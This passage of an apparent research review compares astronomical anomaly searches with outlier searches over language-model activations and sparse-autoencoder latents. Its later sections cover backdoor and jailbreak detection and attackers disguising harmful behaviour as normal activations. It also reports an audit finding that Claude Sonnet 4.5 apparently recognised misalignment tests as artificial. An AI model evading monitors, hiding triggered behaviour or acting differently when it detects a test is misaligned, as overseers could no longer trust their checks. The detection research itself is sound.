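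At least 11 of the 23 uncatalogued objects probably belong to known classes: four likely supernovae, six pairs of stars that eclipse each other and one probable flare on a red dwarf. The team also described two stars that varied by more than one magnitude (a factor of about 2.5 in brightness) with no regular period. They guessed that one was a red dwarf with large spots and did not settle on an explanation for the other. None of the uncatalogued objects was extreme on any of the three measurements the team examined most closely. They presumably stood out because of a combination of measurements, which could be why nobody had catalogued them.

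The 277 outliers were about one in 8,100 of the objects in the data, and nobody knows what the team would have found farther down the rankings. To get some idea, the team added 15 fake light curves to each area and ran the algorithms again. Nine imitated real events, such as microlensing, in which the gravity of a passing object briefly makes a star behind it look brighter. The other six were simple shapes, such as a sudden step in brightness.

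In the Andromeda area, 13 of the 15 fakes ranked in the top 32. In the disc, which had about 30 times as many objects, only 8 ranked in the top 90, although 14 ranked in the top 1,200. The real search of the disc had stopped at 63 outliers, so a search of that depth would have found at most 8 of the 15. The worst-ranked fake, at around 400,000th in the disc, was a flat line with some noise. It imitates a star that does not vary, so it should rank low. A more serious miss was a pulsating star in an eclipsing pair, which ranked 408th even in the smallest area.

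### Learning from the person who checks

With active learning, an expert who has rejected 50 satellite trails can stop seeing them. The algorithm shows the expert a few highly ranked objects to label, then uses the labels to re-rank the rest.

Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019), in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, tried this on light curves with an algorithm called Active Anomaly Discovery. It starts with an ordinary isolation forest, in which every object ends up in one final compartment of each tree. Each compartment has a weight that scales how much it contributes to an object's score, and at first all the weights are equal. When the expert confirms that the top-ranked object is an anomaly, the algorithm simply presents the next one. When the expert rejects it, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity that, slightly simplified, is

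penalty = (average shortfall of labelled anomalies) + (average excess of labelled ordinary objects) + ‖w − w₀‖²

The shortfall is how far an anomaly's score lies below a threshold, and the excess is how far an ordinary object's score lies above it. In the last term, w is the list of new weights and w₀ is the list of equal weights the forest started with, so this term keeps the new weights from moving too far from w₀.

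The researchers tested Active Anomaly Discovery on 1,999 objects from a public supernova catalogue. They counted rare types of supernova as anomalies, along with objects in the catalogue that were not supernovae at all. Two supernova specialists who had not worked on the algorithm checked the top 40 candidates from each method. They found 2 anomalies among 40 objects chosen at random, 6 among the ordinary isolation forest's candidates, and 11 among those from Active Anomaly Discovery.

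The improvement is a little smaller than it looks. According to a note in the paper, one of the 11 appears unusual only because its brightness measurements in the catalogue are wrong. The study's rules exclude such artefacts, so a stricter count would be 10 against 6. The numbers are also small, and all the objects were already in a catalogue. The experiment shows that feedback can make better use of an expert's time.

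Later tools use feedback in other ways. Astronomaly, for example, ranks objects with an isolation forest and asks the user to rate how interesting some of them are, from 0 to 5. It then trains a second model to predict how the user would score the rest, and adjusts each prediction according to how close the object is to those already scored.

Protege, an extension of Astronomaly, selects objects without needing an outlier score. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how interesting the user will find an object and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It shows the user objects with high predicted interest, along with some whose predictions are very uncertain.

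PineForest, from the group behind the ZTF search, uses an isolation forest but changes its trees after each label. It scores every tree by how quickly the tree isolates the labelled anomalies compared with the labelled ordinary objects, then replaces the worst trees with new random ones.

### The same tools on stars and on galaxies

*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, September 2026) tested each of these three tools on 430,431 ZTF light curves, each reduced to 11 measurements, and 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, each reduced to 41. With each tool, the user labelled 100 objects one at a time, counting variable stars as anomalies in the light curves and merging or disturbed galaxies as anomalies in the images. The user then checked the next 100 objects in each ranking without giving the tools further feedback.

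| | Protege | PineForest | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 100 light curves:** variable stars | 83 | 78 | 38 |
| of which uncatalogued | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| artefacts | 14 | 20 | 54 |
| **Next 100 light curves:** uncatalogued variable stars | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| artefacts | 9 | 20 | 97 |
| **First 100 images:** disturbed galaxies | 19 | 70 | 29 |
| **Next 100 images:** disturbed galaxies | 22 | 43 | 23 |

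Protege did best on the light curves and worst on the first 100 images. The gap between 83 and 78 could be chance, but the reversal between the two datasets is far too large for that. A team that chose a tool for images by its record on light curves would have chosen badly. The ranking also depends on whether one counts all variable stars or only uncatalogued ones. Protege found the most variable stars in its first 100 light curves, but over all 200, PineForest found 39 uncatalogued variable stars, Protege 15 and Astronomaly 12.

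Astronomaly might have done poorly on light curves because of the test conditions, since its users normally label many objects before retraining it. Sreejith and Nichol therefore ran another test in which they used each tool as its designers intended and gave it 15 known RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, as examples. Artefacts still made up 90 per cent of Astronomaly's top 100.

The same test showed how much results can depend on software details. Before any feedback, the researchers checked where each tool ranked 50 other RR Lyrae stars. Their median rank was 57 in PineForest's isolation forest and 1,199 in the one that Astronomaly and Protege both started from, which came from a different software package and had a different number of trees. Feedback then brought the median rank down to 34.5 for both PineForest and Protege, but only to 665.5 for Astronomaly.

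Variable stars and disturbed galaxies are common and familiar, and the user named them in advance. The comparison therefore measures how fast each tool learns what a user wants, which is closer to a targeted search than to an open one. Sreejith and Nichol also ran a more open search of the Euclid images, with no set list of classes. Sreejith labelled 10,000 images, using Protege for the first 1,800, until it ran out of memory on a laptop, and PineForest for the rest. Before any of the image searches, the researchers removed 43,288 likely artefacts, or 13 per cent of the images, because these would have crowded out everything else. They do not report how many real oddities this also removed.

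This search produced 799 unusual objects, which Sreejith sorted into eight groups made up along the way. After the researchers looked at them all again, the largest groups were 270 merging galaxies at various stages, 202 galaxies with rings, and 202 peculiar ones that fitted none of the other groups. There were also 29 gravitational lenses or possible lenses, in which the gravity of a foreground galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into arcs. Twelve of these were convincing, and astronomers already knew of all twelve. The other 17 were less certain, and nine of them appeared in none of the Euclid lens catalogues the researchers searched.

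### A hundred million Hubble images

The largest of these searches covered the Hubble Space Telescope archive. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) used a neural network called AnomalyMatch, which works directly on images instead of a list of measurements. They were looking for edge-on protoplanetary discs, which are discs of gas and dust around young stars, seen from the side. These look rather like a hamburger or a butterfly. Astronomers know of very few, so the search began with three examples.

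AnomalyMatch learns from unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. It slightly alters an unlabelled image, for example by rotating it, and classifies the result. If the classification is confident, the network uses it as a provisional label and learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy of the image. Meanwhile, the user looks at the top-ranked images and adds new labels.

O'Ryan and Gómez soon noticed that other odd-looking objects were getting high scores, and began labelling those as anomalies. Their final training set had 1,025 ordinary images and 375 anomalies, including 178 mergers and 63 lenses. The ordinary images included artefacts and dense star fields, so the network learned to give those low scores.

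The trained network scored all 99.6 million images in two and a half days, and the researchers inspected the top 5,000. Many showed the same object more than once, because the catalogue used to cut out the images often splits a large object into several. Removing the duplicates left 1,339 objects. O'Ryan classified these by their appearance and by searching for published work on anything at the same position.

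Merging galaxies accounted for 629 of the 1,339 candidates, nearly half. Another 163, or 12 per cent, were ordinary galaxies or artefacts that the network had wrongly scored as anomalous. That is far below the 68 per cent of artefacts in the ZTF search, but ZTF's algorithms had no labels to learn from. The search set out to find edge-on protoplanetary discs, but it found only two, both already in the literature. O'Ryan and Gómez say this is because the known discs had become part of the training set, and because Hubble rarely photographs such discs by accident, since astronomers choose its targets.

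The number of new finds depends on how one counts. The European Space Agency's January 2026 announcement, *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive*, gives nearly 1,400 anomalous objects, more than 800 of them undocumented. The paper gives 810 with no published work, but the undocumented objects in its results table add up to 852. Of those, 103 are the network's mistakes, which leaves about 750 of possible interest. The table also lists 140 candidate lenses, 54 of them already published. The remaining 86 match the number of new lenses given in the abstract, but the introduction gives 138.

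Astronomers inspected 1,300 of the finds by eye, so "confirmed", the word used in The Debrief's *Hubble anomalies*, is too strong. O'Ryan and Gómez did not model any of the lenses, and they describe the new ones as candidates that need modelling or further observations.

### Whether feedback leads back to the familiar

Active learning trains a tool to favour what its user already recognises as interesting, so it may stop showing them anything else. An astronomer labelling Bell's charts for flickering quasars could easily have marked the first pulsar's trace as interference, and the software would then have ranked similar traces lower.

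Some results support this worry. Ishida and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,223 simulated light curves, which included three kinds of anomaly: 184 pair-instability supernovae (a stand-in for new physics), 45 microlensing events and 47 supernovae of a rare faint type. In the top 145, the ordinary forest found 4 pair-instability supernovae and 7 microlensing events. With feedback, the algorithm found 112 pair-instability supernovae but only 5 microlensing events. Neither method found any of the faint supernovae. All three kinds counted equally as anomalies, yet nearly all the improvement was in finding the most common kind. When only microlensing counted as an anomaly, the algorithm found 11 events.

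The results were similar on the real supernova catalogue. The ordinary forest's six anomalies included three superluminous supernovae, which are at least ten times as bright as normal ones, and an active galaxy. The 11 anomalies found with feedback included none of these, but five were supernovae of the rare faint type that both methods had missed in the simulation. Only one object, a microlensing event, was on both lists, so together the two methods found 16 different anomalies. An expert who had used only the version with feedback would have missed five anomalies that the ordinary forest ranked in its top 40.

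Protege's search of light curves also returned mostly known objects. It had learned to find the variable stars the user wanted, which made up 83 of its first 100 results, but only 3 of those 83 were uncatalogued.

Defenders of active learning can reply that a search without feedback wastes most of an expert's attention. In the ZTF search, experts spent two thirds of their time on artefacts, which left less time for strange objects of any kind. The tools also include some protection against narrowing the search. Protege is designed to present objects for which its predictions are uncertain, PineForest keeps adding new random trees, and Active Anomaly Discovery penalises weights that move far from their starting values.

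Some evidence also suggests that a search with feedback can find kinds of object that were not among its examples. AnomalyMatch gave high scores to a lensed quasar, which appears as several bright points around a galaxy, before anyone had given it an example. O'Ryan and Gómez added that quasar to the training set and then found four more. All five were already known, but they were new to the network. The Euclid search also found lenses, rings and mergers without anyone naming those classes beforehand. However, Sreejith could recognise all of these on sight and label them, so they do not show what would happen to an object no one recognised.

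None of these studies compared searches with and without feedback on a class that the person labelling does not recognise, a comparison that would settle the matter. The evidence so far suggests that feedback is very good at removing artefacts and finding more of what a user likes, but that it can somewhat reduce the variety of what is found. The supernova result suggests an easy precaution, which is to reserve part of the checking time for the original ranking.

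### New members and new classes

The three searches that set out to make discoveries, in the ZTF, Euclid and Hubble data, found new individual objects but reported no new class of object. They involved looking at about 11,600 objects in total, and yielded 23 uncatalogued sources from ZTF, nine new lens candidates from Euclid and about 750 undocumented objects from Hubble. The Euclid search also produced 202 ring galaxies, for which Sreejith and Nichol knew of no existing Euclid catalogue.

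New members of known classes can still be valuable. Astronomers know of only a few hundred jellyfish galaxies, which trail long streams of gas as they fall through a cluster, and the Hubble search added 18 candidates. But reliably finding more jellyfish galaxies does not show that a method would find a new class of object, as pulsars were when they were discovered.

If these data contain a new class, it is most likely to be among the objects without a clear class. O'Ryan and Gómez could not classify 43 of the Hubble objects, none of which had any published work on them, and some may not be galaxies. The 202 peculiar galaxies from Euclid are a mixed group, and several of the uncatalogued ZTF sources have no firm type. But failing to classify an object does not show that it belongs to a new class. Bell's group soon had several pulsars and could time their pulses, whereas most of these objects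 have been seen only in single images, and nobody has followed them up.

The lack of new classes has several possible explanations, which these studies cannot distinguish. There may be few new classes to find, especially in the Hubble archive, which astronomers have studied for decades. Bell, by contrast, was working with a new kind of recording. New classes may also be present but rank too low for anyone to have checked them, as one of the ZTF fakes, a pulsating star in an eclipsing pair, did.

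An expert may also have already looked at a member of a new class and failed to recognise it. Malanchev and colleagues warn that this can happen when the expert does not know the relevant field well enough or cannot get time on the right telescope. They therefore published all 89 real objects from their search, including those they had not found remarkable. O'Ryan and Gómez likewise released their 43 unclassified objects so that other astronomers could try to identify them.

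## Applying the survey procedure to a model's activations

The case for applying this procedure to language models rests on an analogy. Researchers have built parts of a similar procedure, but no published work appears to have run all of it on one model, from choosing the text to following up the top-ranked finds. Researchers can use the analogy to identify possible steps and anticipate likely mistakes, but not to estimate success rates, because the 68 per cent artefact rate in the ZTF search came from one camera and the stars it photographed.

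### The steps and their counterparts

| Sky survey | Language model |
|---|---|
| A region of sky | A body of text to run through the model |
| 42 measurements of each light curve | Activations at one layer, or the strengths of SAE latents |
| An outlier score for each object | The same algorithms, applied to activations or latents |
| Removal of satellite trails and faulty columns | Removal of texts and latents that stand out only for their formatting |
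| A search of existing catalogues | A check against existing labels and concepts already known to matter |
| New observations of the best candidates | Steering, and new prompts written to test the find |

The choice of text limits the search much as the choice of sky limits an astronomical survey. An SAE can learn latents only for things that occur in its training text, and *SAFER* (2025) describes the scarcity of safety-specific text as a key challenge. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), adapting a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B to an equal mix of safety text and general text raised the number of safety-related latents found with one set of prompts from 54,390 to 58,729. The new list included 11,776 latents that were not on the old one, so about 7,400 of the old ones had dropped out.

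A public dictionary can also have deliberate gaps. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire. It has 65,536 latents, but they found descriptions for only 61,521, which they suggest may be because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Anyone searching that list for dangers may therefore miss many of the most likely candidates.

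The outlier scores can be computed for activations without changing the method, because an isolation forest works on any list of numbers. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) ran one over the vectors a language model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary, to score how anomalous each token was. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) ran one on a language model's representations of time series, to find anomalies in the data rather than in the model.

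Formatting in text is the closest equivalent to a satellite trail in an astronomical image. According to *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), most syntactic anomalies in text consistently activate between one and three latents at each layer, so a researcher could list those latents and set them aside. Deleting them would be a mistake, though, because a quirk of the training text can become a real property of the model.

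Jiang and colleagues found such a case in 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. Latents for mathematics, lists and typesetting code in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the answers. When the researchers read the examples, they saw that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the answers. A filter for formatting would have discarded this correlation, but Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some coding problems that had several parts and featured a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was built on the same base model, never used it.

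People still have to inspect the highest-ranked candidates. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for comparing latents with a classifier's predictions and errors, which serves a similar purpose to the ZTF team's web viewer. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a clear example of follow-up in a model of molecules. One latent seemed to respond to carbonyl, a common chemical group. Setting that latent to zero made the model produce the same molecule with a different side chain where the carbonyl had been.

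### Ranking inputs, latents and patterns

A researcher with a corpus and an SAE can choose what to rank. Ranking texts by how oddly the model processes them is closest to what the ZTF team did, since each text, like each star, is a single object. If several odd texts share something new, a person has to notice it.

Ranking latents skips the grouping stage, because a latent already groups the texts that activate it. An odd latent is therefore the closest counterpart to a new class of object in astronomy.

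Norris's other kind of discovery, a new phenomenon among known objects, corresponds to an odd pattern among familiar latents. For example, two latents might occur together unexpectedly, or one might become much more active between two stages of training. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a method that learns which latents usually follow which from layer to layer as the model processes text on a permitted subject, then flags text that produces unusual sequences.

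Jiang and colleagues looked for latents that occur together, which is how they found the Tulu-3 phrase. They scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which latents i and j are both active. The score is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only occur together. Two latents that are each active in 1 per cent of texts would both be active in 0.01 per cent by chance. Their score reaches 0.6, a cutoff the researchers used, when both are active in about 0.32 per cent.

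The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, and many of the strongest are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose labels had little in common. To test this method, they added 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations, but a language model that read the same texts sometimes missed them, depending on the order of the texts.

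On real data, some pairs pointed to bias. In a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. Other pairs only reflected where the text came from. In a general collection, question-and-answer latents occurred with software latents because much of the text came from StackExchange, a site where programmers ask each other for help. The method runs Llama 3.3 70B on text written by others, so a strange pair is primarily evidence about the text. A separate experiment was needed to show that Tulu-3 had picked up the habit.

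An unusual set of active latents may also have an uninteresting cause, such as unusual wording. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that changes in the set of active latents did not match changes in meaning as people judge it.

### The argument for using SAEs on unknown concepts

All of this assumes that SAE latents are worth ranking, but SAEs did poorly in some of their best-known tests. Peng and colleagues describe two. In one, researchers assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The classifier trained on latents was no better, even when examples were scarce, badly balanced or mislabelled. The other test used 500 concepts and texts written to contain them or not.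 Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE. Prompting and further training also beat SAEs at steering. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they test SAEs on the wrong kind of task, because the researcher supplies the concept every time. An SAE is bound to be at a disadvantage there, since its copy of an activation can't contain more information than the original. But unlike logistic regression, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody has named.

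They add that errors matter less in discovery. A latent for surprise that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector. But it may still be accurate enough to give researchers the idea that surprise attracts clicks, which they can then test without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly.

Most of the evidence for this comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Their method trains an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that each summarise a whole text. It then fits a regression that predicts an outcome from the SAE's latents, with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero, and keeps the latents whose weights are not zero. A language model describes what each of these latents responds to, and the description becomes a hypothesis.

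The description is what people end up using, so it matters how much gets lost in the labelling. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that activate a latent and texts that don't. Let S(Ẑ) be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

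where recall and precision measure how well the description and the latent agree, and the denominator is close to 1 for anything rare. Suppose a latent is active in 5 per cent of texts and separates outcomes by 0.16. If its description has recall and precision of 90 per cent and fits the same share of texts, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.055. At 80 per cent the right-hand side is 0.21, and nothing is guaranteed.

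The researchers tried the method on the click rates of news headlines, the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in the US Congress. It produced 20 hypotheses for each. When they tested these on texts the method had not seen, 45 of the 60 were significant after correcting for multiple tests. The best of three rival methods produced 24 significant hypotheses. On the speeches, the new method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the best rival took 15 hours and cost $69.92 on a smaller sample.

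Movva and colleagues also checked whether their findings were already known, as astronomers do when they search the catalogues. An earlier study had published 300 short phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches, of which 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted party after they controlled for the phrases. The other five were the equivalent of objects already in a catalogue. Some of the 67 that were not significant may have been true but redundant, because the test included all the hypotheses at once.

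### Objections to the argument

The same five researchers wrote the hypothesis paper and the position paper that relies on it, so there is less independent support than two papers might suggest, though this is no reason to doubt the numbers. Jiang and colleagues, a separate group, provide some independent support.

A more serious difficulty is that these searches had an outcome to predict. The researchers didn't know that surprise mattered, but they knew they cared about clicks, and they used clicks to choose which latents to read. Someone looking for an unforeseen danger in a model has no data labeled with that danger. A broad outcome can partly substitute for the missing label. Peng and colleagues mention a study that used SAEs to find what predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. It found a high win rate for toxic answers without anyone having to name toxicity first.

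The latents may not be stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) discusses the inconsistency of SAE dictionaries. It also cites tests that report substantial failures to recover the known true directions in artificial data, and notes that it remains unclear when recovery works. Bell's colleagues detected the pulsar with a different telescope and receiver before they believed in it. The equivalent check for a latent is to train another SAE and see whether the latent reappears.

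A ranking over a whole corpus can also miss a latent that goes with high scores in one kind of text and low scores in another, because the two effects cancel out. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for different kinds of text, but a researcher has to think of those kinds first.

Peng and colleagues answer most complaints about unreliable latents by saying that a hypothesis can be tested afterwards. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) includes this step in its method, which generates large numbers of hypotheses and formally tests them. Testing removes false finds, but it does not reveal concepts that the SAE never learned, which are the ones an auditor would most want to know about.

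### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Among working systems that resemble an astronomer's outlier search, most rank inputs. They are usually built for out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this for image classifiers. They train an SAE at each of several layers and record each latent's average strength for each class of image, such as a breed of dog. The classifier assigns each new image a class, and the system computes the cosine similarity between the image's latents and that class's averages. The system flags the image as unfamiliar if the similarity, averaged over the layers, is low.

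On one classifier, this gave an average AUC of 0.924 across eight sets of unfamiliar images, against 0.894 for the best of seven older methods. On another, the averages were closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. The system did very poorly on some individual sets. Even on the classifier where it did best, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted 84 per cent of the images in the hardest unfamiliar set.

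*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) also found that familiar images in each class activate a consistent pattern of latents. Language models have no such classes, so versions of the procedure for them use other references. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) counts how many additional latents a prompt activates and gives the count to a one-class support vector machine. The classifier separated successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from failed ones with what the paper calls "reasonable accuracy".

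*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares many such methods. Applying one of them to SAE latents instead of activations accounted for much of the improvement over older approaches. But it isn't settled that latents are the better measurements, because on two of the five larger models, a Gaussian mixture model, the same tool the ZTF team had used, slightly outperformed the new methods, with AUCs of 0.942 and 0.925. On a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, no unsupervised method reached an AUC of 0.80, possibly because a weak model doesn't represent the difference well enough for any score to detect it.

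These systems can report that an input is strange, but that falls short of discovering a new concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) comes a little closer. It held back images of one class, a fish called the tench, while training SAEs, then examined how the SAEs represented them. The results suggest that a concept may be novel if the SAE represents it badly while other concepts are unaffected. The latents could exclude most of the unseen images, though this sometimes reduced accuracy on familiar ones.

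### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An ordinary-looking input can set off an unusual process inside a model. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to flag outputs that a model produced in an abnormal way, without first explaining what the normal way is.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with a deliberate quirk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-type names, and were then tested on picking out the Bob-type prompts among harder questions with new names.

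Astronomers would recognize these anomaly scores. The local outlier factor, applied to activations, reached an average AUC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. On Llama, a count of SAE latents that had never been active on the trusted questions reached 0.737. Detection was often near perfect on arithmetic, but on questions about city populations, where Llama had learned the quirk, the average detector did no better than guessing (AUC 0.494).

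Changing the score rarely helped. The local outlier factor and a simpler distance from the trusted average did well and badly in the same cases, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the simpler distance and the latent count was 0.99. In astronomy, the ranking of the tools changed between stars and galaxies, so it made sense to try several. Here, most of the scores depended on the same activations and made the same distinctions. A detector based on how much each part of the model affected the answer had a lower correlation (0.60), but adding its measurements to the activations didn't improve the results.

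The original version of the experiment also contained an artefact. It used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type, detection improved on only one task and stayed the same or got worse on the others.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points to a deeper limitation. Current dictionary methods identify which latents are active, but not the mechanisms, which are the parts of the network that turn some latents into others. Two answers could involve the same latents even if the network computed those latents in different ways.

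### Grouping answers by how the model produced them

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) try to capture those routes in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. For each of 300 ambiguous questions, they sampled 500 different answers from the model Qwen3-8B. They recorded an embedding of each answer's meaning and a signature of its causes, which estimates how much each latent active on the question raised or lowered the probability of the answer's words. The latents came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what part of a layer does to its input.

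Their algorithm then sorts the answers into groups so as to minimise

H + βₑDₑ + βₐDₐ

H rises with the number of groups and the evenness of their sizes. Dₑ measures how much meanings vary within a group, Dₐ measures how much signatures vary, and the two β's set the weight of each. Nobody has to specify an answer of interest beforehand. The groups had the lowest combined variation in 94 per cent of settings, but this measure put the rival methods at a disadvantage because each had used only meanings or only signatures. Better evidence comes from steering, where pushing the model along a group's signature changed the relative probability of that group's answers.

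The method has a drawback as a search for the unforeseen, because it gives more weight to probable answers and dissolves groups that seem to consist of noise or outliers. This produces tidier groups, but an astronomer would want to examine the dissolved ones.

### The missing feedback loop

Active learning gave astronomers some of their best results, but no published system appears to use it on latents.

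The closest existing procedure is probably the one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which looks for a secret trigger in a suspect model. It ranks prompts by how unusual the suspect model's activations are compared with a reference model's, then gives the top and bottom of the list to a language model acting as judge. The judge guesses the trigger and writes two sets of similar prompts, one that should activate it and one that shouldn't. The judge then receives the results and guesses again. However, this procedure ranks prompts, and no person labels anything.

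*Dictionary Learning* (2025) calculates that the amount of feedback needed to teach a learner a set of features from comparisons of sampled activations grows with roughly the square of the number of dimensions. Re-ranking latents that an SAE has already found should need far less, since a user would only have to teach the software which ones are dull. The user could start by rejecting formatting latents, as astronomers reject satellite trails. As with the supernovae, it would be wise to keep checking part of the original ranking too.

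### Where the analogy fails

Outlier scores measure rarity, which is a poor guide to danger. The chemistry model has a latent that identifies one rare chemical group without error, while the best single neuron is almost useless for it. This latent is a real and rare representation, but it is harmless. If a model checked whether every answer would please the user, the latent responsible would be active in nearly every conversation, so no outlier score would flag it. Skipping common latents is riskier than skipping common astronomical objects, because astronomers have already studied those objects, while another model wrote most of the labels on the common latents.

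Rarity also means less in a corpus than in the sky, because a researcher can make a latent less rare by adding texts about its subject but can't change the number of quasars in a patch of sky.

In other ways a model is much easier to study than the sky. Bell had to wait weeks for the scruff to come back, but a researcher can rerun a text in seconds, change one word, or remove a latent and see what happens. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small SAE on the steps in a model's written reasoning about maths problems. They averaged the directions that went with reflection (steps in which the model rechecks its work) and subtracted that average from the activations. In their worked example, the model stopped checking itself, wrote less and still got the right answer. Adding the direction had the opposite effect.

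This is far stronger follow-up than most astronomers can do, but it confirms only that a direction has some effect. Zhang and colleagues had another model label the steps as reflection, backtracking or neither, so these behaviours had names from the start. Their example of a novel behaviour, confidence, is also a concept they chose to examine.

Finally, unlike the sky, a model can adapt to the people searching it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, cite work in which attackers made harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations, and they regard this as a weakness of every method that looks for outliers in activations. Their own method does not use activations. It makes many copies of the model with slightly different weights and records how the error on a new input rises and falls from copy to copy. If the error on trusted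 inputs rises and falls with it, the model is probably handling them all in the same way. If not, the method flags the new input.

The idea is that a hidden mechanism must not disrupt ordinary performance, so it will tend to depend on changes to the weights that have little effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs. The method reached AUCs of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors (behaviours set off by a secret trigger), even where the backdoor had been hidden from activation-based detectors. But it still needs a set of inputs that the model is known to handle normally. If an unwanted mechanism is also active on those inputs, the method will treat it as normal.

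## What open searches have found in production models

Developers have run several open searches on production models, the ones their customers use. The searches found representations that affect behaviour, but the best-documented finding concerned a problem the developer was already watching.

### What grew inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on safety and capabilities, with its new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit of the model's internals before release. To the company's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a leading language model. The audit included model diffing, which compares two models, or two stages of one model's training, to find what changed inside.

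The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot (a saved copy of the model) from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, they used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of text. They averaged each latent's strength over all the tokens in a set and ranked the latents by how much that average had grown. (Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once.)

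Four of the sets were tests for misalignment, which give a model a chance to do something its developers would not want, such as blackmailing someone whose emails it has read. The researchers drew attention to four latents, which ranked as follows among the ten that grew most on each test:

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
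| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7th | – | – |

The "honeypots" are scenarios that an AI wrote to tempt the model. The "machine-generated text" latent is active on boilerplate and nonsense, and the "rationalism and AI safety" latent is active on discussions of AI risk and websites such as LessWrong. The four latents suggested that the final model represented these scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early snapshot had.

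They fill 10 of the 40 places in the four top tens. Judging by their labels, the latents in 14of the other 30 places respond to formatting, computer code or fragments of words. One latent for the colons after field names in JSON, a common data format, was in the top ten on three of the four tests. Others responded to general kinds of writing, such as business email or personal stories.

A latent labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" ranked first on the financial crimes test and appeared on two others. It may be another sign that the model treated the scenarios as fiction, or its label may be wrong. The researchers left it out of their follow-up experiments, so although the ranking was open, people chose which of its results to pursue.

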